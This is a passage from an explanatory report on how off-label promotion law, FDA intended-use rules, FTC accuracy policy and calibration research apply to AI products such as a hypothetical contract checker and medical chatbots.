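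## Off-label promotion and AI systems sold for any purpose

The rewritten advertisement for the contract checker covers only supply contracts, but a shopkeeper who buys the program can still upload a lease. Medicines raise the same problem, because doctors often prescribe a drug for something the FDA never approved it to treat. The law allows this practice, known as off-label use, but bars the drug's maker from encouraging it.

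### What doctors may do and companies may not

The FDA regulates medical products, while the states regulate the practice of medicine, so once a product is on sale for one use, a doctor can choose it for another. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Davis, 2024) gives the example of the Wingspan stent, which the FDA approved for opening narrowed arteries in patients who keep having strokes because of them. A surgeon who puts the stent in a patient without that condition is using it off-label.

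Davis notes that several medical associations support off-label use where it is appropriate. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, adds that some patients, such as children, may have no alternative to off-label drugs because researchers can't ethically or practically run trials on them. But Kim also describes a doctor who prescribed Adderall, a drug for attention deficit disorder, to about 800 children for weight loss. Doctors who prescribe off-label must know the evidence for it, and may face a malpractice claim if they choose badly.

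The company has far less freedom, although the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act contains no sentence that forbids off-label promotion. The government gets there in four steps:

1. A drug's intended uses are the ones its maker sells it for, which the FDA infers from the maker's words and conduct.
2. If the maker promotes the drug for a new use, the promotion is evidence that the maker now intends that use.
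3. The FDA hasn't approved the drug for the new use, so the maker is selling an unapproved new drug.
4. The Act requires adequate directions for each intended use. The label has none for the new use, so the drug is also misbranded.

Suppose the maker of Arbitraer, the imaginary allergy tablet for adults, sends pediatricians a brochure about treating six-year-olds. The tablets haven't changed, but the maker now intends them for children, whom neither the approval nor the dosing instructions cover. The offense is selling the drug for that use, and the brochure is evidence of the maker's intent. Courts have limited how far prosecutors can use truthful speech in this way, notably in *United States v. Caronia* (2012). Drug companies have paid some very large settlements over off-label promotion.

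The restriction on off-label promotion protects the approval system. If one approval let a company advertise a drug for any use, the company would have little reason to pay for trials of a second use.

### How the FDA infers intent

Under its intended use rule, 21 CFR 201.128, the FDA can infer a company's "objective intent" from the company's statements, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of its distribution. It doesn't have to find out what executives were thinking. When the agency revised the rule in 2021, some commenters asked it to consider only promotional claims. It refused and, in the Federal Register (2021), cited decades of cases in which sellers had made no claims or had denied an obvious intended use.

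A jury convicted people who owned or worked at a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, that sold synthetic marijuana as incense labeled "not for human consumption." Another jury convicted a man whose website sold the active ingredients of Viagra and Cialis "for research only." In a case about balloons of laughing gas sold in the parking lot of a rock concert, the court reasoned that the sellers needed no label or advertisement because buyers could tell from the setting what the balloons were for. A product's design can also be evidence of intent, as when a manufacturer sells a stent for one purpose but makes it in a size that suits another.

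The hardest question was whether a company intends a use merely because it knows about it. One sentence of the old rule, quoted in FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, required a manufacturer to provide adequate labeling for any other use it knew customers would make of its product. Read literally, this would have applied to nearly every drug company, since they all know something about how doctors use their products. The FDA proposed deleting the sentence in 2015, published a different revision in 2017 that never took effect, and removed the sentence in 2021. Under the current rule, a company is not considered to intend an unapproved use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing the drug for it.

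A maker's knowledge of off-label use still counts alongside other evidence, which is why the law firm Skadden (2021) concluded that the FDA had returned to its original position. If half of Arbitraer's prescriptions were for children, that alone would not show that its maker intended the use. If the maker also paid its sales staff to visit pediatricians, both facts would count against it. The protection covers only products that already have some approval, and only their use by health care providers, so it would not have helped the incense shop.

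### Sharing research on unapproved uses

A drug company may know more than anyone else about an off-label use, and doctors benefit from hearing what it knows. The FDA's January 2025 guidance, *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information*, explains how a company can share research about an unapproved use without being accused of promoting it. The guidance covers material that companies send on their own initiative to people who prescribe or administer medical products, but not messages to patients.

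The material must be truthful and not misleading. It must include everything a provider needs to judge the research's strengths, weaknesses, validity and clinical usefulness (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Scientific Information*, 2025). The studies must be scientifically sound, their conclusions must follow from their results, and they must take account of existing knowledge, so a company can't send out a paper that other researchers have refuted (McCarter & English, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communications Regarding Unapproved Uses of Medical Products*). The FDA dropped the 2023 draft's requirement that the research also be clinically relevant. If a company meets the conditions, the FDA promises not to treat the communication, "standing alone," as evidence of a new intended use, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025).

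As of March 2026, the FDA still listed the guidance as "not for current implementation" while the White House budget office reviewed its paperwork requirements.

Its approach would suit the contract checker's vendor when it sells to law firms. Suppose the vendor has run the small lease test, in which the checker found 24 of 40 risky clauses. It could send lawyers the full result, including the 16 misses and the sample size, without advertising the program for leases. The lawyers could then decide whether a tool that catches 60% of risky clauses is useful to them. The vendor should also tell shopkeepers about the 60%, as a warning. The FDA doesn't treat a company's safety warnings to doctors about an unapproved use as evidence that the company intends that use, and a regulator of AI claims could sensibly adopt the same rule.

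### Finding a substitute for the label

The off-label doctrine depends on a product having a label, and a general-purpose AI model doesn't have one. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for an advisory committee, notes that the models underlying many AI products generally have no specific medical use. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, a reading of a lease and an opinion on a rash isn't using it off-label, because no document specifies which of these uses the chatbot is for.

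A drug's label marks the limits of its approved uses and keeps the company from extending them without first bringing the FDA evidence for the new use. A substitute for AI systems would ideally do both.

The obvious candidates for an AI equivalent of a drug's label are the usage policy, the model documentation and the intended purpose. A usage policy sets out what a vendor's customers may and may not do with a system. Model documentation, such as a system card, describes what the developer tested. The EU's AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, promotional and sales material, and technical documentation.

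Two cases to try them on are the contract checker, as originally advertised, and a hypothetical chatbot whose terms of service disclaim medical advice but whose commercials show a father asking it about his daughter's rash.

| Possible boundary | Is reading a lease within the checker's uses? | Is medical advice within the chatbot's uses? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Yes, unless the vendor forbids it | No |
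| Model documentation | No, since the vendor tested only supply contracts | Depends on which tests the vendor reports |
| EU intended purpose | Probably, since the advertisement names no type of contract | Probably, since the commercials show it |

A usage policy is a poor boundary for the checker because it mostly lists prohibited uses and allows the rest, whereas a drug label lists approved uses. The policy is more useful for the chatbot, whose vendor is advertising something that its own terms disclaim. A regulator could enforce a rule against that without consulting doctors. But the vendor could comply by deleting the disclaimer and keeping the commercials, and would then be selling the same chatbot with less warning. A drug company can't comply by deleting a contraindication from its label. The rule would also favor vendors with vague terms over vendors with specific ones.

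Documentation gives the best answer for the lease because it follows the evidence. For a shopkeeper whose lease contains five risky clauses, the checker would find all five about 95% of the time if the 99% detection rate carried over (0.99⁵), but about 8% of the time at the 60% rate in the lease test (0.6⁵).

But a boundary based on documentation can still be too generous. Kim cites a 2022 review of 86 AI systems for reading medical scans, 70 of which did worse on data from outside their developers' own collections. About half of the systems lost no more than 5% in accuracy, and a few lost more than 20%. These systems were still doing the job their developers had built them for, but on different data. A checker tested on one industry's supply contracts might also do worse on another's. The chatbot's developer could report a high score on a medical exam and argue that it had documented medical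 use, although the Oxford-led trial found that people using chatbots did much worse than the chatbots did alone.

The intended-purpose standard works best for the chatbot. It takes account of the commercials, so the vendor can't disclaim them in its terms, just as the incense shop couldn't rely on "not for human consumption." It also leads to a sensible result for the checker. A vendor that advertises to everyone with a contract is responsible for how the program does on leases. If it switches to the honest advertisement, leases fall outside the intended purpose, and a shopkeeper who uploads one is making a personal choice, like a doctor who prescribes off-label, but with much less knowledge.

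The provider still writes the documents that determine a system's purpose, so it can widen that purpose by changing its advertising. The AI Act limits this mainly for systems in its high-risk categories, whose providers must declare accuracy levels and get a new assessment if the purpose changes. Those categories probably don't include a contract checker for shopkeepers.

### The vendor that claims nothing

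In the United States, the FTC already requires evidence for any use a vendor advertises. The off-label doctrine would add most where a vendor escapes that duty by dropping its advertisements, because a regulator using the FDA's approach to intent would look at the vendor's other conduct. If the contract checker had an upload button marked "Lease," or its vendor bought a mailing list of commercial tenants, the vendor would be selling the checker for leases, no matter what it wrote on its website.

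Suppose there is no such button or mailing list, but the vendor's records show that 300 of the 1,000 contracts uploaded last month were leases. If the FDA's rule applied and the users were doctors, that knowledge alone would not be enough to show that the vendor intended the program for leases. The exception makes sense for drugs, because a doctor exercises independent judgment and the manufacturer isn't in the room when the doctor prescribes. Neither reason applies here, because the shopkeeper has no special training and the vendor's program receives the lease and could reject it.

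That is a good argument for a stricter rule when a vendor sells AI to the public. Once a vendor knows that many customers rely on the system for a use it hasn't tested, it should have to test that use, warn customers or block it. But a vendor could avoid the rule by keeping no records, and one that tried to comply would have to look more closely at its customers' documents. Taken literally, the rule would also apply to almost everything people do with a general-purpose chatbot. It would be more workable if it covered only uses that are both common and likely to cause serious harm, such as asking about symptoms but not asking for recipes.

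### Medical software

The doctrine already applies to some AI because the law defines medical devices, like drugs, by their intended use. Software its maker intends to diagnose or treat disease is a device, and many devices need FDA clearance before sale. Manufacturers usually get clearance through the 510(k) process, by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

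In August 2025 the FDA sent a company a warning letter about its marketing of a cleared software product. According to *AI Claims — Yay or Oy?*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, the marketing suggested that the software could assess or predict a person's risk of falling or of cognitive decline. It didn't explicitly mention diagnosis, but the FDA found that it implied a clinical function beyond the cleared use. The firm warns clients that words such as "detect," "predict" and "screen" can turn a wellness product into a medical device, even if the software hasn't changed.

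To bring its case against Workado, the FTC had to allege that the 98 percent figure was wrong or unsupported. The FDA objected to these claims because they went beyond the software's clearance, regardless of how well it predicted falls. The company had to stop making them or apply for a new clearance. Regulators of most other AI products can't rely on a clearance in this way.

Generative AI makes the shortcut less reliable, because a product can go beyond its intended use without anyone at the company deciding that it should. The FDA's discussion paper gives the example of a program that summarizes a patient's conversation with a doctor and may hallucinate a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned. Another example is an app that looks up known interactions between herbs and drugs. The FDA generally leaves such apps alone as low-risk, but a generative version might invent an interaction,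 or advise the patient to take a different combination, which is a new medical function.

The staff answered that a manufacturer will have to adequately demonstrate the limits of its product's behavior, which is much harder than stating them, especially for a company that builds on someone else's model. The paper proposed no new policy and noted that the FDA had not yet authorized any AI device with an "unlocked" model, meaning one that continues to learn.

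Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, explored the same problem in February 2026 with two real products. TORTUS listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. Numan's health coach, Nu, is sold as a wellness tool, and Numan plans to have it explain customers' blood tests. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records participants' views, not MHRA policy. The participants thought the boundary depended heavily on context. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinary lifestyle advice, but they felt it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication. They thought Nu would approach the boundary when it began to interpret an individual's medical data.

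The participants also distinguished a system that tells a user "You may have this disease" from one that says "You have this disease," and considered only the second likely to be a medical device. This test is weak on its own, because a vendor could pass it by putting "may" in every answer, and a worried user would probably do much the same thing after reading either sentence. The participants' broader view was better. They thought a product's status should ultimately depend on what it does and the risks it poses, and that a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was insufficient. On that view, the chatbot with the rash commercials would have a hard time avoiding device law in Britain. It might also be a device in the United States, where the FDA focuses its oversight on software that gives patients individual diagnoses or treatment recommendations.

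The participants wanted manufacturers to build in technical guardrails that stop people using a product outside its purpose, rather than rely on disclaimers. But if a regulated product refuses to answer, the patient can put the same question to a general-purpose chatbot that has no such guardrails. They therefore recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice altogether. The Oxford-led trial gives that proposal some support, since using a chatbot didn't help people identify the condition. But a ban would need a clear line between advice and information, and the participants thought the current rules were already unclear about when medical information becomes a diagnosis. They gave the example of telling a user that he is anemic rather than that his iron is low.

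### Davis and Kim on off-label medical AI

Davis accepts that doctors will use AI devices off-label and wants manufacturers to prepare for it. She proposes a binding FDA rule with a separate approval route for AI devices. Manufacturers would have to consider foreseeable off-label uses, including any testing they had done, and publish the safety implications in the user manual. The FDA would keep monitoring devices after approval, and state medical boards would require AI training for doctors who use them.

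Davis draws on *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a case about a surgical robot whose manual warned against using it for prostate surgery on obese patients. A surgeon did so anyway, and the patient suffered serious complications. Washington's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. The case shows that a company can give specific warnings about a use it doesn't recommend, and she argues that such warnings would protect manufacturers from lawsuits.

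Manufacturers may object that her rule would lengthen an already slow approval process. Davis rightly replies that speed isn't worth sacrificing patients' safety, but this doesn't address the patients who would wait longer for a useful device. A more serious difficulty is that the maker of a surgical robot can list the operations a surgeon might attempt, while the maker of a general-purpose model can't list what people might ask it. Warnings also need evidence, and Kim doubts that labeling does much for an untested device, because nobody yet knows what the label should warn about.

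Kim thinks the problem begins earlier, when the FDA clears AI as though it were ordinary equipment. The agency has authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, 96% of them through 510(k). Kim argues that off-label use is especially risky for AI because a model can often do more than its stated use suggests. Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, for example, is cleared only to flag scans that a doctor should look at urgently. To do that, it has to recognize signs of a stroke, so doctors who find its alerts reliable may start treating them as diagnoses without anyone having tested it for that.

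Kim compares catheters with drugs to explain why existing rules don't prevent this. Doctors use catheters in many unapproved ways, and they can judge from a catheter's diameter and flow rate whether it will work. They can't predict all of a drug's effects on the body from its chemistry, so someone has to test it in patients. Kim argues that AI resembles a drug, but the FDA regulates it like a catheter.

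One of Kim's remedies is to regulate medical AI as a drug, with trials in real clinical settings. But Kim notes that the FDA's drug center would have to acquire expertise in AI and would struggle with constant software updates, and that future systems may have less in common with drugs than present ones do. Kim prefers a new FDA center for medical AI but admits that the agency is unlikely to make one a priority after its 2025 staff cuts.

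Kim also suggests the smaller change of letting the FDA refuse 510(k) clearance because of what a device could do beyond the manufacturer's stated use. This would close the gap between the stated use and the use the device's design encourages. It would also shut out nearly every product built on a general-purpose model, since the model can always do more than the product is meant to do. A contract checker built on such a model could probably draft a will or explain a blood test if asked, and it would be odd to ban the checker for that.

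The FDA already has a milder option. Manufacturers sometimes include a software function but lock it. The agency might not review the locked function, but the manufacturer needs any required authorization before unlocking it. In a product built on a language model, a similar lock would be an instruction or filter that makes the product decline other tasks, and users may find ways around it. The manufacturer would therefore need to test the lock as well as the product, by having people try to get a diagnosis out of it.

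## What an AI system says about its own ability and confidence

A drug's maker or a doctor tells patients what it treats, and drug law controls claims by holding companies responsible for the people and documents that make them. The contract checker can make claims about itself, such as telling a shopkeeper "I review all types of contract" or marking a clause "95% sure." A regulator that wants evidence for either statement must first decide whose claim it is.

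### Whose claim it is

The simplest answer is that both are the vendor's advertising. This is clearly right when the vendor supplied the words. Developers usually give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which users don't see. If the checker's system prompt includes the line "If asked, say that you review all contracts," the vendor has written an advertisement and delivered it through the program.

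The comparison with drug promotion is weaker when the model makes a claim that the vendor didn't write. A drug company sends the FDA its promotional material at first use, but a vendor can't submit replies that don't exist until a customer asks. It can, however, test the model before selling it. Suppose its staff ask the checker about leases 1,000 times in different wordings and get 30 replies with a false promise of a reliable review. At that rate, 300 of every 10,000 customers who ask would get a false answer.

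An AI system's improvised replies look more like the words of a sales representative. In *Standard Distributors v. FTC* (1954), a federal appeals court held an encyclopedia company responsible for its salesmen's false statements even though the company had tried to prevent them. Under that rule, a company can be responsible without a script or proof that a manager approved the words. An AI vendor has more control over its program than the encyclopedia company had over its salesmen, because it can test the program at length before customers use it and correct every copy at once.

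The rule sensibly covers only what a reasonable customer would take as coming from the company. If a user tells the checker to play a boastful senior lawyer and it boasts, nobody is misled.

Some companies have argued that a chatbot's statements are not the company's own claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer that passengers could claim a bereavement fare after traveling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded damages. Its decision has no authority in the United States, but an American consumer agency seems unlikely to be more receptive to the argument, since the FTC looks at what the buyer understood.

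In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the host of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and had good reason to doubt the output. A shopkeeper who asks an AI checker about its own accuracy is in a weaker position than the journalist, because the vendor holds the test results and the shopkeeper has nothing to compare the answer with.

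A wrong "95% sure" might instead be a product defect, like a fuel gauge that reads half full when the tank is empty. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbots. A federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed so far as they arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. A confidence figure could fall under either category, because it is both part of how the app works and a statement to the user. Defect law would do little for the shopkeeper anyway, because it mostly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, and the loss from a bad lease is financial.

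The claim "I review all types of contract" is therefore most like a statement by a sales representative. The "95%" is closer to advertising, because the vendor decided to show a percentage beside every clause and chose how it would look. The model generates the number, but by displaying it the vendor implies that it is meaningful.

### Laws against claiming a license

California holds developers and deployers responsible when their AI systems present themselves as licensed health professionals. State law already reserved certain titles, letters and phrases for people with the right license. AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, makes those restrictions enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its "advertising or functionality." It also prohibits terms that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use is a separate violation,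 and the professional licensing boards can pursue it.

Because of the word "functionality", a company can't defend itself by pointing out that its website never mentioned a doctor if its chatbot introduces itself as one, and a board doesn't have to classify the chatbot as an advertisement, an employee or a product.

AB 489 regulates claims about identity more than claims about ability. It covers a chatbot that calls itself a cardiologist, but probably not one that describes itself as an AI system that reads heart scans better than cardiologists, because that description doesn't imply that a licensed person is involved. A patient might rely on the second claim just as heavily. Nevada's AB 406, passed in 2025, goes further in a narrower field. It bars AI providers from representing that a system can provide professional mental or behavioral health care, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation.

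Responsibility for a chatbot's claims is less clear when a user wrote its persona. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general opened an investigation of Meta AI Studio and Character.AI, which let people write their own chatbot personas, alleging that personas on such services posed as licensed therapists and invented qualifications. A company can say that it didn't choose the words of a persona written by a member of the public, but it runs the system and shows the character to other users. A ban on a short list of professional titles is also one of the easier rules for software to enforce.

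Neither state's law covers the contract checker, because it does legal work. If the checker told users it was a licensed attorney, the FTC could treat that as an ordinary false statement, and the regulators of lawyers would also take an interest.

### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC made a much broader attempt to connect what vendors promise with what their systems produce. It published its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in the Federal Register on July 7 and accepted comments through July 31. The FTC (2026) approved the notice 2–0 and described it as a response to a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models."

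In its proposed policy statement, the FTC says AI companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly," that their systems aim at output that "faithfully and accurately achieves users' stated objectives" (quoted in Arnold & Porter, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). It argues that consumers believe this and rely on it, citing a figure, from a magazine column about research by Anthropic, that over 90% of users don't check AI outputs further. If a company then trains its system to pursue some other aim without telling users, the difference between what it promised and what it delivers can be deceptive.

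The company's motive doesn't matter. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC statement's main example is a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts and doesn't disclose this. The statement applies the same reasoning to a company that adjusts outputs to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI Act, and argues that federal law overrides a state law that conflicts in this way.

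A company can pursue aims other than accuracy if it discloses them, but the FTC requires more than a line in the terms of service. The further a system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be. In its statement, the FTC also accepts that accuracy is rarely the only aim. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes a passage saying that users might expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with "succinctness, clarity, relevance" and other goals, or might ask for something deliberately untrue.

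The proposal mostly doesn't cover hallucinations. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, the FTC's position is that inaccuracies from technological limitations generally don't raise the same concerns.

Suppose the contract checker fails to flag a clause that lets a landlord double the rent. If a landlords' association had paid the vendor to train the program to ignore such clauses, the FTC's theory would fit very well, and few people would object to it. If the program missed the clause because it was trained on too few leases, the miss would count as a technological limitation, even though the shopkeeper would sign the same lease. The vendor's advertising would still need substantiation then, but the statement itself would add nothing.

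### The critics

Groups that seldom agree about regulation opposed the proposal, and much of their criticism concerns treating slogans as promises. In *Public Comment re*, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute point out that the precedents the FTC relies on involved specific and measurable deceptions, such as hidden fees or health claims without a study behind them. Nobody can test "Grok is your truth-seeking AI companion" in that way. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, uses the FTC's own doctrine to argue similarly that much of the quoted marketing is puffery. Under that doctrine, if an implied claim isn't reasonably clear from the advertisement itself, the agency needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that consumers understood it that way. The 90% figure may show that people rely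 on AI outputs, but it doesn't show what they believe about a model's training.

*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by those two advocacy organizations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, identifies another problem in the FTC's footnotes. xAI markets Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered," while Anthropic markets Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure." These are different promises to different customers, so they are poor evidence that the whole industry makes a single promise.

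These objections are strong against an industry-wide promise but weaker against a case about one company. If a sales page calls a contract-review tool "accurate," a lawyer with an answer key can check the claim. Sayyed supports that kind of case and would limit the FTC's theory to verifiable matters, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it identified.

Another criticism is that the FTC assumes a neutral starting point that doesn't exist. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that a model without further training only reproduces statistical patterns in text, and that developers have to engineer accuracy into it. The firm asked three chatbots for the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt. Two also named Martin Luther King and Henry Ford, in different orders, and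 the third named Einstein instead of Ford. None of the lists is wrong, so there is no "best" output for a developer to depart from. The firm's other example is facial recognition, which worked badly on women and people with darker skin until developers deliberately made it more accurate.

This is a good argument about essays and advice, but it is much weaker for the contract checker, because a test of 500 risky clauses provides the external standard that ZwillGen says is usually missing.

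Critics also complained that the FTC applied its principle to some aims and not others. The proposal exempts refusals to produce legally unprotected content and limits imposed for cybersecurity, although an unannounced refusal also steers users away from what they asked for. Inserra and colleagues cite Fable 5, which Anthropic re-released with safety filters that sent some questions to less capable models. They think the proposal would seem to make that deceptive. The FTC could answer that users expect safety limits, but it would then need evidence that they do, as Sayyed argued.

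The three advocacy groups also object to the remedy. A company can usually correct a false claim by no longer making it, but here it would have to rebuild its product to match the FTC's reading of its slogans or publish a disclaimer about its own values. The groups prefer disclosures of existing facts, such as a standard model card or the system prompt, and cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. They also argue that the FTC may police claims about a product but not what the system says, partly because they regard outputs as protected speech.

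The distinction between a system's output and claims about the product does not hold when the output describes the product. "I review all types of contract" is a claim to a customer about what the product can do, and the groups agree that the FTC should police such claims. An agency could act on it without deciding what a good answer about history or marriage would be.

In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, published a few days after comments closed, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. By early December the FTC had not announced a final version. It wasn't required to ask for comments, and the law firm BCLP called its decision to do so "curious" in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). A policy statement doesn't bind courts or create new duties, so companies would mainly learn from a final version which cases the FTC hoped to bring under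 existing law.

### Guessing as a design choice

ZwillGen says a developer has to decide when a model should offer its best guess and when it should admit uncertainty. Users want both answers and accuracy, and more of one often means less of the other. This bears directly on the exemption for hallucinations because, if ZwillGen is right, a hallucination can result from the developer's choice of how readily the model guesses as well as from a technological limitation.

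OpenAI's own research supports this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang in September 2025, explains statistically where false answers come from. Some come from the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the paper's analysis implies that a model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training, because an isolated fact gives it no pattern to learn.

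The rest of the explanation is that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions will score about 30 if it always guesses, while making about 70 false statements, and zero if it always admits uncertainty. Developers who train and select models for high scores will end up with models that guess.

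The researchers propose telling the model in advance that it should answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and taking points off for errors. For a confidence target t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that an answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, each error costs nine points. A model with a 30% chance of being right would expect to lose six points by answering, and one with a 95% chance would expect to gain half a point.

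OpenAI illustrated the trade-off with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini scores two points higher than the model it is compared with, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A vendor could truthfully advertise the higher score.

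This doesn't mean the FTC should treat every guess as undisclosed steering. Every developer has to strike some balance between guessing and declining to answer, and a rule that made all of them deceptive would be useless. But the exemption is too generous if it covers a vendor that knows its system rarely admits uncertainty and doesn't disclose this. Publishing the shares of wrong answers and refusals, as in the table, would let buyers choose.

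### Measuring calibration

Admitting uncertainty helps only if the system is well calibrated. Calibration is perfect if, among the answers given at any confidence level c, the share that are right is also c:

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c

Suppose a new version of the contract checker classifies every clause as risky or harmless and shows a confidence figure. It marks 1,000 clauses "95% sure," and lawyers who check them find that it was right on 870. The figure is 8 points too high, and the checker made 130 mistakes, 2.6 times the 50 a user would expect. Chance can't account for the gap, because with 870 right out of 1,000, the true accuracy is very likely between about 85% and 89%.

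Researchers usually combine the levels into one number, the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. For the checker, with two more groups added:

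| Confidence shown | Clauses | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,000 | 870 | 87% | 8 points too high |
| 80% | 600 | 480 | 80% | None |
| 60% | 400 | 260 | 65% | 5 points too low |

The expected calibration error is 5 points. A vendor that wanted a better number could instead compare the average confidence, 83.5%, with the overall accuracy, 80.5%, and announce that the checker's confidence was "within 3 points" of its accuracy. Both numbers are correct, but the shopkeeper most needs to know that the clauses marked safest to rely on are wrong 13% of the time, which neither number shows.

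A program can also be well calibrated and still be useless. In the vendor's original test, 3,000 of the 3,500 clauses were harmless. A program that called every clause harmless and marked each one "86% sure" would have been almost perfectly calibrated without finding any of the risky clauses. A vendor therefore has to report detection and false alarm rates along with calibration.

The accuracy of a stated confidence level also depends on the mix of documents. Suppose an AI contract checker marks 1,000 clauses with 95% confidence. Of these, 800 come from supply contracts, where it gets 760 right, and 200 come from leases, where it gets 110 right. The 95% figure is exactly right for the supply contracts but much too high for the leases. A shopkeeper checking a lease would still see 95%, even though the checker was right about only 55% of the lease clauses.

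### The evidence for "95% sure"

Like the advertised 99%, a "95%" beside a clause probably implies that someone has counted how often such answers are correct, so the vendor would need that count before showing the figure. Often no one has counted. A developer can instruct a model to write a confidence figure after each answer, and the model then produces the number the same way as the rest of its text.

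To support the figure, the vendor would take a fresh sample of clauses that the current version marked 95%, drawn from the kinds of contract customers upload, and have lawyers judge them without seeing the figure. If the system were right on 950 of 1,000, the true rate would be between about 93.5% and 96%, which is good enough for "about 95%." To say "at least 95%," the vendor would need about 964 right. At three minutes a clause, the lawyers would spend about 50 hours. To support "99.9% sure," the vendor would have to check about 3,000 clauses marked 99.9% and find no errors.

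Each confidence level needs its own sample, so a vendor that shows every whole percentage from 50 to 99 is making fifty claims. It would do better to show three or four levels.

Unlike most failures of substantiation, this one is easy to fix. The vendor can make the figure accurate without improving the checker, by changing "95%" to "87%" and showing no figure for leases until it has enough of them to test. These corrections hold only until the model next changes.

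### Experiments on stated confidence

Experiments have found models badly overconfident. Phan, Gatti, Han and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their confidence when answering *Humanity's Last Exam*. GPT-4o got about 3% of the questions right and had a calibration error of around 90%. This result overstates the problem for ordinary use, because the exam's makers selected questions that leading models got wrong. But in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident and Amplify Human Bias* (2025), Sun, Li, Wang and colleagues found that all five models they studied overestimated their chance of being right, by 20% to 60%, while people of similar accuracy were much less overconfident.

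Models may also fail to adjust their confidence after a poor result. For *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer, Christie and Devgan had people and chatbots estimate their scores before and after several tasks, including identifying hand-drawn sketches. Google's Gemini recognized fewer than one of 20 sketches on average, and afterward estimated that it had recognized about 14. People were overconfident too, but they tended to adjust their estimates after doing a task.

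All of these models are now out of date, and their successors may be better calibrated. A vendor using a newer model can't infer its product's calibration from the old results or from general progress in AI, so it has to measure the product itself.

Users don't compensate for overconfidence on their own. Steyvers, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

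The finding about length is a problem for the contract checker. If its vendor added a paragraph of reasoning beside each flag to be helpful, the paragraph would work as advertising, raising trust in correct and incorrect flags alike. In a related result, Sun and colleagues found that advice from a model made people more accurate but more than doubled their overconfidence.

How a system words its doubt can also affect how people use its answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu et al. had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When it wrote "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. Expressing doubt about a particular answer can therefore help, but no one has shown this for the standing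 notice that a chatbot can make mistakes.

Vendors may not welcome a requirement that their systems express uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang, Ren and Sap, 2024) examined the human ratings used to train models and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. A vendor that trains on customers' preferences will tend to remove the expressions of doubt that help customers most, and a rival that keeps them may look less capable. A rule that applied to all vendors would remove that disadvantage, much as the rule on mentioning side effects applies to every drug company.

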